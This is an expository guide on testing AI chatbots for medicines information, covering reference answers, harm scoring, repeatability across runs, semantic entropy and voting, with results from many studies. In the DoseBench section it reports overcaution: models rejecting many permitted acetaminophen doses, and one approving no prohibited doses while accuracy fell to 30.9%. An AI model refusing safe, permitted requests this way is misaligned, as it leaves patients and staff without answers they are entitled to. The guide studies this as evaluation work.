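Testers have no recording to check an answer about a medicine against, so they have to work out the right answer before running the tool. This is slow, so most published tests are small. They still show where to look for errors: questions that involve poor kidney function, long medication lists, pregnancy or brand names, and questions that leave out a fact the answer depends on.

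### Start from real enquiries

Many hospitals have a medicines information service, where pharmacists research and answer clinicians' questions. Its archive is probably the best source of test questions, because pharmacists have already answered them. If the service has never published the questions, they are also unlikely to be in any model's training text. The tester should remove anything that could identify a patient but otherwise keep the clinician's wording.

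*A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries* (Yorkston, Borrie and Chin, 2026) tested Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in January 2024 on 20 questions that a New Zealand medicines information service had answered in November 2023. Reviewers compared each reply with the service's answer. Only four of Copilot's replies and two of Gemini's were complete enough to start managing the patient with no risk of harm. Most of the others were incomplete, though the reviewers rated none as high risk. A second round in May 2024 gave similar results.

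Results were no better in an earlier American test, in which ChatGPT gave no answer, or an inaccurate or incomplete one, to 74% of 39 questions that pharmacists had sent to a drug information service, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Watch out for fake, AI-generated medical information*. Both results are out of date because the chatbots are several generations old, but the method is still sound.

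A tool that patients will use should be tested with questions from the public. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025) used 76 questions that Thai people had posted on medical websites and social media, and the researchers submitted them unedited.

### Write and date the reference answer first

The Thai pharmacists researched every answer before they queried the chatbots, so the replies could not influence them. It also helps to decide in advance which source takes precedence when two disagree. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), researchers in Leipzig used a German dosing database and the official product information, and preferred the more recent source when they disagreed. If that did not resolve the disagreement, they consulted guidelines, original publications and the European Medicines Agency. Each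 reference answer should include its source and date, because advice may change before the next test.

Reference answers can be wrong or incomplete. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, researchers asked five models about HIV medicines, including whether patients can take rilpivirine with antacids. They marked ByteDance's Doubao wrong for advising a two-hour gap because their reference answer was four hours. But under the US product label, patients should take the antacid at least two hours before rilpivirine or at least four hours after it. A two-hour gap is therefore enough only if the patient takes the antacid first, and a good reference answer covers both orders.

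The correct answer can also depend on the country. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) followed US labels, which limit Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (known elsewhere as paracetamol), to six 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. A seventh tablet would exceed that limit, but the total of 3,500 mg would still be within the general adult maximum of 4,000 mg a day.

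Patients' records are a poor substitute for a pharmacist's judgement when testing a model's answers. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, checked whether coded records from England's National Health Service (NHS) could show which patients had a medication problem. Medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem, and after 30.2% of reviews coded as finding none. Because the codes did not reliably identify patients with a problem, the team had a clinician judge each patient.

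### Oversample the risky questions

A random sample contains few of the most dangerous cases. Of the 100 geriatric patients in the Leipzig study, eight had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure. A tester should therefore set a quota of cases for each kind of risk. The examples below are only illustrations.

| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
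| Kidney function | A list of 12 medicines for a patient with a filtration rate of 24 ml/min | Every dose to reduce or stop, and no needless changes |
| Pregnancy | A woman of 29 is about to start isotretinoin for acne | The need for effective contraception |
| Interactions | Rilpivirine with an antacid | The gap needed in each order |
| Brand names | What does Monomil XL contain? | Isosorbide mononitrate, an angina drug |
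| Over-the-counter doses | 650 mg of acetaminophen at 8 a.m. and again at 10 a.m. | "No", and the earliest time for the next dose |
| Unanswerable | Another 500 mg of paracetamol, with no time given for the last dose | A request for the missing time |

Each group needs enough questions to give a useful estimate of its error rate. The Thai test had four questions in each of 19 categories, and one wrong answer out of four is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to 81%. Even if a model makes no dangerous errors on 30 questions, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. With a limited budget, it makes sense to test fewer groups with more questions in each.

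As with drafted notes, the tester should report the results for each group separately. In any overall error rate, the tester should weight the groups by how often staff ask each kind of question.

### Include questions that nobody could answer

Some real questions leave out a necessary fact, and others contain a false premise, such as a drug that does not exist. Kousar and colleagues asked models 230 questions, 42 of which either lacked a necessary fact or needed clinical judgement. The models recognised between 7.1% (Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model) and 78.6% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra) of those 42.

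Invented drugs can appear in the question itself, as in Mo and colleagues' test of fake names with the endings of real drug names, or among real drugs in a patient's medication list. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models can pick out fabricated medications, and models have mistaken Pokémon names in such lists for medicines. Lists should have their own test items because the user is usually asking about something else, such as whether the doses suit the patient's kidneys. In a hospital, the unknown name might be a misheard or misspelled drug that the patient really takes. A good answer points out the name, because skipping it without comment could leave a medicine unchecked.

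Each unanswerable question should be paired with an answerable version, because otherwise a tool that tells everyone to ask a pharmacist would pass the test. The paracetamol question, for example, can appear once without the time of the last dose and once with it.

### Score harm separately from accuracy

Researchers often mention harm without measuring it. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of research on AI in pharmacy, found 196 studies that discussed harm from inaccurate output. Most mentions of hallucination were superficial, with no analysis of what could happen to the patient.

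The Leipzig study shows why harm needs its own score. Its quality score has a maximum of 21 points, with up to four each for completeness, giving references, the suitability of those references, correct dose recommendations and dosing accuracy, and one for advice such as consulting a professional. The researchers could also deduct points for poor language or irrelevant material. Wrong doses could injure someone and missing references could not, but an otherwise perfect answer with either fault would get 13 points, or 62%.

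The researchers therefore graded possible harm separately, using the World Health Organization's categories of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The grader should assume that someone follows the answer without checking it. The number of answers in each category is more useful than an average. If the categories are scored from 0 for none to 4 for death, nine harmless answers and one potentially fatal one average 0.4, which is below the score for mild harm.

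The Thai study used a simpler scale of no, low and high risk, but reserved "no risk" for answers that were entirely accurate and complete. The harm score therefore partly measures accuracy, because even a harmless error counts as a risk. The scale did capture a serious omission when all three chatbots, answering a question about pregnancy and breastfeeding, failed to recommend contraception during treatment that could harm a fetus. A tester who only checked whether each sentence was true could have missed this.

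Pharmacists should also answer a sample of the questions, so that the hospital can compare the tool with its current service. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Pharmacists in Prescription Review Tasks* (2025) compared 18 models with pharmacists in this way.

### Older chatbots: worse for sicker patients, and wrong again a week later

The Leipzig researchers gave four chatbots the discharge medicines of 100 real patients, who took 11 drugs each on average. They included each patient's kidney filtration rate in the prompt and asked whether any dose needed adjusting. They asked in two languages and in two rounds eight days apart, which produced 1,600 answers. The chatbots were the October 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite, a tool that searches the literature.

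The quality of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite fell as kidney function declined, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.36. Possible harm rose more clearly, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.48. This may be partly because "no change" is often correct when kidney function is nearly normal, while a patient with failing kidneys may need several different adjustments, any of which the tool could get wrong. The prompt also left out body weight and the reason for each drug, which a pharmacist might want to know. Scores were up to 4.8% higher in English than in German.

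The researchers call the answers highly reproducible because average scores in the two rounds differed by only 0.8% to 6.0%. But similar averages are weak evidence of repeatability, because answers that improve can cancel out others that get worse. When Gemini answered in English about patients on 10 to 14 drugs, its score for correct doses differed by 16.9% between rounds and its harm score by 12.5%. Both differences were statistically significant, although with so many comparisons, some significant differences may be due to chance.

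The Thai researchers repeated one question from each of their 19 categories after 1, 7 and 14 days. The scores did not change, and a chatbot that first answered a question incorrectly did so every time. About half of ChatGPT's answers were fully correct. Those chatbots date from March 2025, but Kousar and colleagues found that newer models also repeat their errors.

### "Can I take another dose?"

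DoseBench, a benchmark by Kousar and colleagues, has 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, 145 of them from Reddit. Two annotators independently labelled each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" and agreed on 222. Each of eight models answered every question five times, and its most common decision counted as its final answer. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Correct | Runs that matched the most common answer | Said yes to a prohibited dose | Recognised an ambiguous question |
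|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 92.6% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 87.4% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 93.6% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini answered yes to prohibited doses more than three times as often. One of its answers allowed 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. That answer accounted for the daily total of 4,000 mg but not the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

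GPT-5.6-terra, the newest of the four, was the most consistent but answered barely more than half the questions correctly. Many of its errors were overcautious, and it recognised only 51.4% of the permitted doses. For a hospital, such errors are much better than GPT-4o-mini's, but people will soon stop using a tool that rejects too many safe doses.

Some of the low accuracy may come from the strict labels, since the ordinary prompt did not specify which product limits to apply. The researchers tested this by adding a sheet of dosing facts to the prompt. Accuracy rose for all eight models, but the best, GPT-5.6-terra, reached only 67.0%. It still answered yes for 14.9% of prohibited doses and became worse at identifying ambiguous questions (66.7%, down from 78.6%), possibly because a full set of rules made incomplete questions look answerable.

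All eight models approved fewer prohibited doses when given a checklist of what to consider (strength, timing, earlier doses and missing information). GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, less than it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. A tester who measured only false approvals would have judged this the best result in the study.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

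Reviewing all of a patient's medicines is harder than judging one dose, because the model must identify which drug might be a problem. Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, on this task using the coded records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model had no reference texts or free-text notes.

The team selected 300 patients. One hundred met at least one of ten established indicators of unsafe prescribing, another 100 were similarly complex but met none, and the last 100 were simpler cases. After the team excluded 23 patients for poor data, an expert clinician reviewed the model's output for the other 277.

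| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem, and the model flagged the patient | 206 of 206 |
| Had no problem, and the model raised none | 59 of 71 |
| Had a problem, and the model identified every issue correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Also received a fully correct proposed action | 71 of those 121 |
| Fully correct output, including correct "no problem" verdicts | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 100% sensitivity for this system, although more than half of its outputs contained a mistake. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use than in this sample, where three quarters of patients had a problem. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had one, the model would, at the same rates, flag all 100 and about 152 of the other 900, so most alerts would be false. The share of false alerts could be lower if the model raises fewer false alarms about simpler patients.

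The 100% is probably also too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before judging each patient. The researchers checked for this bias by running the model ten times on each patient. Patients flagged the first time were flagged again 96.4% of the time, but those not flagged the first time stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. The run that the clinician had seen matched the clinician's verdicts 95.7% of the time, against an estimated 87.8% for a repeat run. These two rates should have been about equal if the verdicts had been independent of the output the clinician saw. A better design has the clinician list the problems before seeing the output.

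The quality of the reviews also varied far more than the chatbots' answers did in Leipzig or Thailand. An AI judge scored each run from 0 to 1, and the gap between a patient's best and worst runs averaged 0.55. Writing a long review involves many more choices than answering a short question, so the repeatability of short answers does not show how repeatable reviews will be.

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

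| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with an anti-inflammatory drug, without asking a specialist |
| Following a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting several heart medicines that a frail woman of 80 had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Treating ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up 3.75 mg |
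| Factual error | 25 | Giving the wrong contents for a brand |
| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

Factual errors made up only 14% of the failures. Five of these 25 errors were hallucinations about what a medicine contained, and at least three of the five involved the brand Monomil XL. It contains isosorbide mononitrate, but the model's review of one patient implied that it contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots, another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and a third that it was an opioid. Testing a model with a single question about a brand can therefore miss such errors. The inconsistency is not non-determinism in the strict sense, because the patients' records differed.

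The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is applying knowledge rather than having it. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that most medical hallucinations come from faulty reasoning. However, the 14% figure depends on how the team defined its categories. Not knowing that British prescribers combine tablet strengths is arguably also a knowledge gap. If the 30 failures about NHS practice count as missing knowledge, the share rises from 14% to 31%.

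The prompt may also have caused some of the failures. It required specific actions and allowed a referral only if the model also stated what needed to happen, which discouraged referrals in uncertain cases. But the prompt also included a warning that duplicate prescriptions are often intentional and an instruction to consider end-of-life care. The model still made both kinds of mistake, so adding a warning to the prompt is not enough to prevent them.

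The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if staff acted on them without review, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm, because the model's advice to stop verapamil immediately did not account for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. None seemed likely to be fatal. These proportions apply to routine reviews of long-term medicines and may understate the harm from failures in emergency prescribing.

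As in Leipzig, results were worse for patients with longer medication lists. Based on the clinician's marks, the average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Normand and colleagues also compared six model configurations. Google's medically tuned MedGemma 27B scored 0.239, while Gemma 3 27B, the comparable general model, scored 0.196, so medical tuning can help. But gpt-oss-120b, which had no medical tuning, scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting. The comparison probably favors that configuration, because the reference answers came from the clinician's comments on its output.

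### Newer models and handwritten prescriptions

gpt-oss-120b is no longer close to the best available model, but newer ones still confuse brands. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, gave 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5. Each model read every prescription three times and filled in a form with fields such as drug name, frequency and duration. It also had to give each drug's active ingredient, which it usually had to infer from the brand name because the prescription did not state it.

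| Model | Score for the medicines | Invented drugs or wrong ingredients per reading | Blank fields wrongly filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 1.00 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 0.88 | 17.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 0.74 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 0.92 | 20.7% |

Most of the errors in the middle column were wrong active ingredients for drugs that were on the prescription. These errors are hard to spot because the brand name beside them is correct. Software can avoid them by looking up a brand's ingredients in a drug database instead of relying on the model to generate them.

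The medicine scores covered every column in the medicine table and counted a near miss in any field as completely wrong, so they do not mean that the models misread half the drugs. Indian brands may be rarer in training text than American or European ones, so a hospital elsewhere should repeat the test with its own prescriptions and brands.

Muse Spark 1.2 made the fewest fabrications but also skipped the most fields that people could read. It left 24% of the hard-to-read fields blank, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that counts only fabrications would give a model a better score for leaving out a medicine.

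### Why licensing exams are a poor guide

Vendors often report that a model has passed a professional exam. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, tested five models on 480 questions from China's pharmacist licensing exam in April 2026. All five exceeded the 60% pass mark, with scores ranging from 72.5% for ChatGPT 5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi 2.6.

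Exam questions are easier than real enquiries because the examiner has already selected the relevant facts and the right answer is listed among the options. Normand and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed medical exam questions so that the right answer became "None of the above". Accuracy fell in one case from 85% to 60%, which suggests that models partly rely on recognising a familiar option. In Huang and colleagues' test, the average score was 89% on questions with one best option, but 69% when the models had to find every correct option.

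Exams also use tidy wording. In 2024, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic names for the same drugs in exam questions and found that models were sensitive to the change (*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*). Those models are old, but the Monomil XL and RxScribe results show that brand names remain a weak point.

Exams usually don't reward caution either. Huang and colleagues told the models to reply only with the letters of their chosen options, which ruled out requests for missing facts and answers such as "I don't know". Every question counted equally, whether a wrong answer would be harmless or fatal. *Don't stop the heart* similarly criticizes MedAgentBench, a benchmark for AI agents, for testing potassium dosing with a single rule. Small errors in potassium doses can cause lethal heart rhythms, and a real patient's dose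 depends on more than one rule.

None of these studies tested the same models on both a licensing exam and real enquiries, so the size of the gap in performance is unknown. A failed exam is still a good reason to reject a tool. If the tool passes, testing it on 50 questions from the hospital's own medicines information archive and scoring the answers for harm would be more informative than a second exam.

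## Measuring how much answers vary between runs

To measure repeatability, a tester asks each question several times and counts how often the answers agree. Published agreement rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because researchers define agreement differently.

### Setting up the test

Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026), in *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, show how to test a product that is accessible only through its ordinary web page. They put 79 common questions about lung cancer to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, five times each. Every run began in a new browser session with the cache and cookies cleared. They kept the default settings, added no instructions and saved all 1,185 answers. They could not set or record the temperature because the products do not show it.

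A hospital with more access to the system can do better:

1. Save the prompt, model version, settings and time of each run, the same record that helps to explain a changed answer.
2. Use the settings that staff will use. A test at temperature zero is a poor guide to a product that runs at 1.
3. Start a new session for every run, with any memory feature off.
4. Choose the number of runs and the rule for a match before reading any answers.
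5. Spread the runs over quiet and busy hours, since the load on the server can change the output, but finish within a few days so that the vendor is less likely to change the model midway.

Runs on different model versions measure reproducibility rather than repeatability. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on medical software defines repeatability as agreement under the same conditions and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to language models. Many clinical papers use the two words interchangeably, so a reader has to check which conditions the researchers kept the same.

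### Same text, same answer, same advice

Suppose a man with a stomach ulcer asks whether he can take ibuprofen for backache, and three runs give these invented answers:

- "No. Paracetamol is a safer choice."
- "No, take paracetamol instead."
- "No. Try naproxen instead."

No two texts are identical, but the final answer is "no" every time. The advice to take naproxen is dangerous, because naproxen is in the same drug class as ibuprofen and can also make an ulcer bleed.

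*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of agreement. TARr@N, the total agreement rate for raw output, is the percentage of questions for which all N runs produce identical text. TARa@N is the percentage for which all N runs give the same final answer, such as "no" or option B. The ibuprofen question would count toward TARa@3 but not TARr@3, and neither measure would detect the naproxen.

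Judging whether two answers give the same advice requires clinicians and a written rule. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim counted answers as equivalent if a patient would reach the same understanding from each, and they classed a question as non-reproducible if even one of five runs deviated meaningfully. A rule for questions about medicines should be more specific. It might count two answers as matching only if they agree on the drug, dose, route, frequency and maximum dose, and on any warning that would change what the reader does. Drafts of a whole note almost never match, so a tester can instead check whether each dose, allergy and follow-up instruction is the same in every draft.

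Two reviewers should apply the rule separately to at least some of the answers. The lung cancer researchers judged equivalence together, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed.

Agreement rates also fall as N, the number of runs, increases. If a model departs from its usual answer in 10% of runs, all the answers agree 59% of the time in a test of five runs and 35% of the time in a test of ten. One vendor's TARa@5 is therefore not comparable with another vendor's TARa@10.

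### How many runs

If an error appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the error | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 4 |
| 20% | 67% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 230 |

*Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (2026) recommends repeating high-risk prompts at least three to five times, ideally on different dates. Using different dates helps catch changes in the product, but five runs would more often than not miss an error that occurs in 10% of runs. So some of the lung cancer questions that passed all five runs may also be unstable.

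Running each question only a few times is less of a problem when there are many questions. If each of 100 questions had an error in 10% of runs, a tester who ran each one five times would expect to see errors on about 41 of them. That is ample evidence that the tool is unreliable, though it doesn't show that the other 59 answers are reliable. A sensible plan is to run every question five times, then run the most dangerous ones, such as the methotrexate dose, at least 22 times.

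The formula holds only if the runs are independent and the reviewer recognises the error. If a product stores its first answer and serves it again, 22 runs provide no more information than one.

### What repeated runs have found

Atil and colleagues made five models as deterministic as their vendors allowed, setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed. In February 2025 they ran each model ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none of them medical. The table gives some results for prompts that included a few worked examples.

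| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) | Same option in all ten runs (TARa@10) | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 38.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% | 31.5% |

GPT-4o was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mathematics questions, but far less repeatable. Across all the tests, longer outputs were associated with lower agreement between runs, both in the text and in the chosen option. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between actual runs of the same test. The paper also reports a gap of about 70 points between two hypothetical runs, one that gets a question right if any actual run did and one that gets it wrong if any actual run did.

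These models are old, but newer ones still change some answers. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 each answered a laboratory medicine exam three times. Agreement between runs, corrected for chance, was above 0.7 for both models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the lung cancer study, ChatGPT and Gemini each gave five clinically equivalent answers to 76 of the 79 questions (96.2%), and Claude did so for 70 (88.6%). This difference could be due to chance. The questions were easier than most that reach a hospital pharmacist, because the researchers excluded any that depended on an individual patient's characteristics.

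Agreement was much lower when models had to extract numbers from documents. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, uploaded 36 sepsis studies to three chatbots in 2024 and repeated the exercise twice, two to six weeks apart. For background details, such as study design and patient characteristics, 76.3% to 91.3% of outputs agreed across sessions. For clinical outcomes, such as deaths, only 44.8% to 65.6% did. The researchers did not control the model version or temperature, so updates may explain part of the variation. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56.9% of the clinical outcome outputs agreed but only 27.8% were free of errors, so many of the outputs that agreed must have been wrong.

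Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of temperature in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*. They gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, with and without physical examination findings, and ran each version 250 times at each of five temperatures. The table shows how often the model's leading diagnosis was right.

| Case | With examination, temperature 0 | With examination, temperature 1 | Without examination, temperature 0 | Without examination, temperature 1 |
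|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Myxedema coma (severe thyroid failure) | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Ascending cholangitis (infected bile ducts) | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

With the examination findings, a higher temperature only did harm. Each answer had to list three diagnoses, so a perfectly repeatable model would have listed the same three in all 250 runs. GPT-4o averaged 4.5 different diagnoses across the runs at temperature 0 and about 26 at temperature 1.

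Without the examination findings, the model never included cholangitis among its three diagnoses in any of the 1,250 runs. The patient's jaundice and tender abdomen appeared only in those findings, so a doctor without them might also have missed it. But a doctor could have examined the patient before settling on a diagnosis, whereas the prompt required exactly three diagnoses in every answer. Four cases are too few to generalise from, but they show that 250 matching runs can all be wrong.

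Consistency also varies widely between studies of AI for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies. In one, only 32% of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent across repeated queries. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The patients and methods also differed, so the difference in consistency cannot be attributed to the models alone. Only nine of the 31 studies repeated any queries, and only three fully reported settings such as temperature.

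### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between reported rates comes from how researchers define a match. GPT-4o's agreement rates of 36.8% and 99.6% on logical deduction come from the same ten runs, scored under different definitions. Scores on a scale are even harder to compare. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* rates five chatbots' consistency on questions about bone stress injuries between 1.89 and 2.56 out of 3. These scores cannot be converted into a share of questions with matching answers.

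A model's total score can stay steady while its individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology*, GPT-3.5 answered the same 335 cancer biology questions five times and scored between 60% and 62% each time, but it changed 21% to 33% of its answers from one attempt to the next. Newly correct answers roughly offset newly wrong ones, which may also have happened in the Leipzig study's average scores for kidney dosing.

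The tasks also differ in how much their answers can vary. General advice about lung cancer appears in thousands of leaflets, whereas a treatment plan for one patient involves many separate choices, each of which can change between runs. The number of runs, the temperature and the time between runs also affect measured repeatability. A repeatability figure is therefore informative only for the same kind of task under similar conditions, so a hospital will usually have to measure its own.

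### Rewording the question

Repeating a question in the same words doesn't measure how much answers vary with wording, and two clinicians rarely type the same words. A tool could answer "yes" to one wording of a question in ten runs out of ten, and "no" to another wording in ten out of ten. A tester who used only one wording would find perfect repeatability, even though clinicians on the same ward could receive opposite advice.

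Shyr and colleagues tested three models with five instructions that asked for different styles of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses first or updating probabilities. They ran each instruction 100 times with each model on each of 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, which gave 912,000 answers. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Similarity scores varied less for the real cases than for the exam questions. The answers of Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, changed least in meaning when the instruction changed, so consistency alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

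This kind of similarity score suits long explanations better than doses. Two paragraphs that differ only in the dose, such as 15 mg versus 50 mg, are likely to score as almost identical. For medicines, comparing the doses themselves is safer.

Some changes to the instructions affect accuracy much more than others. When Oami and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", accuracy barely changed for most of the extraction tasks. When they told Gemini 1.5 Pro to look for problems in its answer and improve it, the share of outcome data without errors rose from 27.8% to 63.0%, though both figures have wide confidence intervals.

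A hospital can word each important question in about five ways that should not change the right answer. One version might use a brand name, as Gallifant and colleagues did with exam questions, and others an abbreviation, a common misspelling or a different order of drugs. The tester then runs each version several times. If each version gets the same answer every time but the answers differ between versions, the wording is the cause, and lowering the temperature will not help.

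### Using variation to find errors

Shyr and colleagues found little evidence that a tool could use variation between runs to warn of wrong answers. Under four of the five instructions, GPT-4's repeatability was about the same for cases it diagnosed correctly and incorrectly. But they judged accuracy using answers that physicians had graded in an earlier study, not the new runs, and their similarity scores covered the whole explanation, not just the diagnosis.

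Semantic entropy is a more targeted measure. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford group answers by meaning and calculate how widely they are spread. For an invented question about a starting dose, it works like this:

1. The software asks the question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ.
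2. Another model compares the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "5 mg twice a day" and "5 mg every 12 hours" do. "10 mg a day" follows from either of them but does not imply them, because it leaves the timing open, so it goes in a different group.
3. The software counts the answers in each group. Here six give one dose, three give another and one gives a third, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
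4. It multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign.

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, a split of nine to one scores 0.33, and ten different meanings score ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by that maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which the example scores 0.39. The tester chooses a cut-off using questions with known answers, and the tool withholds or flags anything above it, but nobody can tell from the score which dose is right.

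Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set from the life sciences. It was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For a simpler measure based on word probabilities, the figure was 69%, and guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2023, but the method needs only the text of the answers, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial product.

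The software can group answers wrongly. In one test, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm. Long documents also take a lot of computation to check, because the software has to split the text into separate claims, write questions about each claim and collect three new answers to each question. A letter with 30 claims would need at least 90 extra answers. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved detection on two sets of general questions by rewording the question before sampling, as described in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*. Rewording would also help to catch answers that depend on how the question is phrased.

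### Majority voting

With majority voting, the software submits the question several times and returns the most common answer. Voting makes the output more repeatable, but it improves accuracy only if the right answer is the most common one. The table applies to questions with only two possible answers.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs is right | Majority of 25 runs is right |
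|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that extra samples reinforced the wrong answer when small models were tested on hard science questions. A tester cannot tell from the votes alone which row a question belongs to.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested voting on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. For most models, they took the most common of 20 answers. Voting changed average results by less than one percentage point. Combining three different models did not eliminate errors either, because all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions when they had no reference texts.

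Voting is easiest when the output has fixed fields. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that chooses US billing codes by running its model several times in parallel and taking a vote on each element. The parallel runs avoid extra waiting, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of runs.

Voting on each field separately would be risky for prescriptions. For example, three runs might produce drug A 10 mg twice a day, drug A 5 mg once a day and drug B 10 mg once a day. The most common drug, dose and frequency would combine into drug A 10 mg once a day, which none of the runs produced. The software should instead count each whole prescription as one vote.

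### Errors that repeat on every run

If all ten answers give the same wrong dose, they form one group with a share of 1, so semantic entropy is 0. Majority voting returns the wrong dose. Both methods measure agreement, so neither detects the error. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic errors.

Wrong answers that repeat across runs are common. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered US medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The rate also varies between models. When four models took a Chinese nursing exam twice, the share of answers that were the same both times but wrong ranged from about 7% of matching answers for DeepSeek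 V3 to 25% for Sider Fusion, calculated from the counts in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*.

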